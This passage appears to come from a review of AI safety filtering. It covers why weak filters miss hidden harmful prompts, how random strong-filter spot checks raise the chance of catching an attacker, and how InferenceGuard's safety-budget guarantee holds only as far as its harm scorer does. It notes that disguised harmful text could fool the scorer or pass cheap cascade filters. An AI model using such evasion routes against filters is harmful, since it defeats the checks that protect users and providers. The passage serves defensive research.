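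The first theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, since that filter could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The objection is weaker for a provider that worries mainly about its users, because the provider can use a copy of its own model as the filter.

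Running a filter strong enough to catch the attack on every request would roughly double the cost. A cascade would not solve this, because the hidden prompts look innocent to the cheap first stage. Random checks would work better, because each attempt adds to the attacker's risk of being caught. If the provider runs the strong filter on a random 1% of exchanges, someone who sends 100 harmful requests has a 63% chance of being caught at least once.

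### Guarantees that depend on a score

Some steering methods come with a guarantee. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method meant to keep answers safe with a probability approaching one.

Each answer starts with a safety budget. A scorer gives every new piece of text a harm score of zero or more, and the program subtracts it from the budget. With a budget of 1 and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the remaining budget is 0.8, then 0.5, then −0.1. An answer that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty.

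The guarantee follows from the infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. The program is designed to minimize the average penalty, and even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. If a way of generating text has a finite average penalty, it must therefore stay within the budget with probability one. Limiting only the average harm, as the Lagrangian method does, is weaker because harmless answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a harm of 0 and one with a harm of 5 have an average harm of 0.5.

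The proof covers an idealized version of the method, with infinite penalties and a search over every possible answer. A real program can do neither, so InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and searches a limited number of continuations, with a small network that reads the model's internal state to predict how they will turn out. Because the proof doesn't cover these approximations, InferenceGuard can still produce unsafe answers. Its answers were safe 91% of the time with Alpaca 7B and 100% of the time with Beaver 7B, which already had safety training.

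The guarantee also defines safety only by the scorer's output. If the scorer gives a disguised harmful passage a cost of zero, the budget stays full and the theorem still holds, even though the answer is dangerous. The guarantee is therefore compatible with Ball and colleagues' proof that, in some settings, no efficient program can score harm accurately. Ji and colleagues say their work does not focus on resisting deliberate attacks. An attacker could fool the scorer, much as one would fool a classifier, without violating the guarantee.
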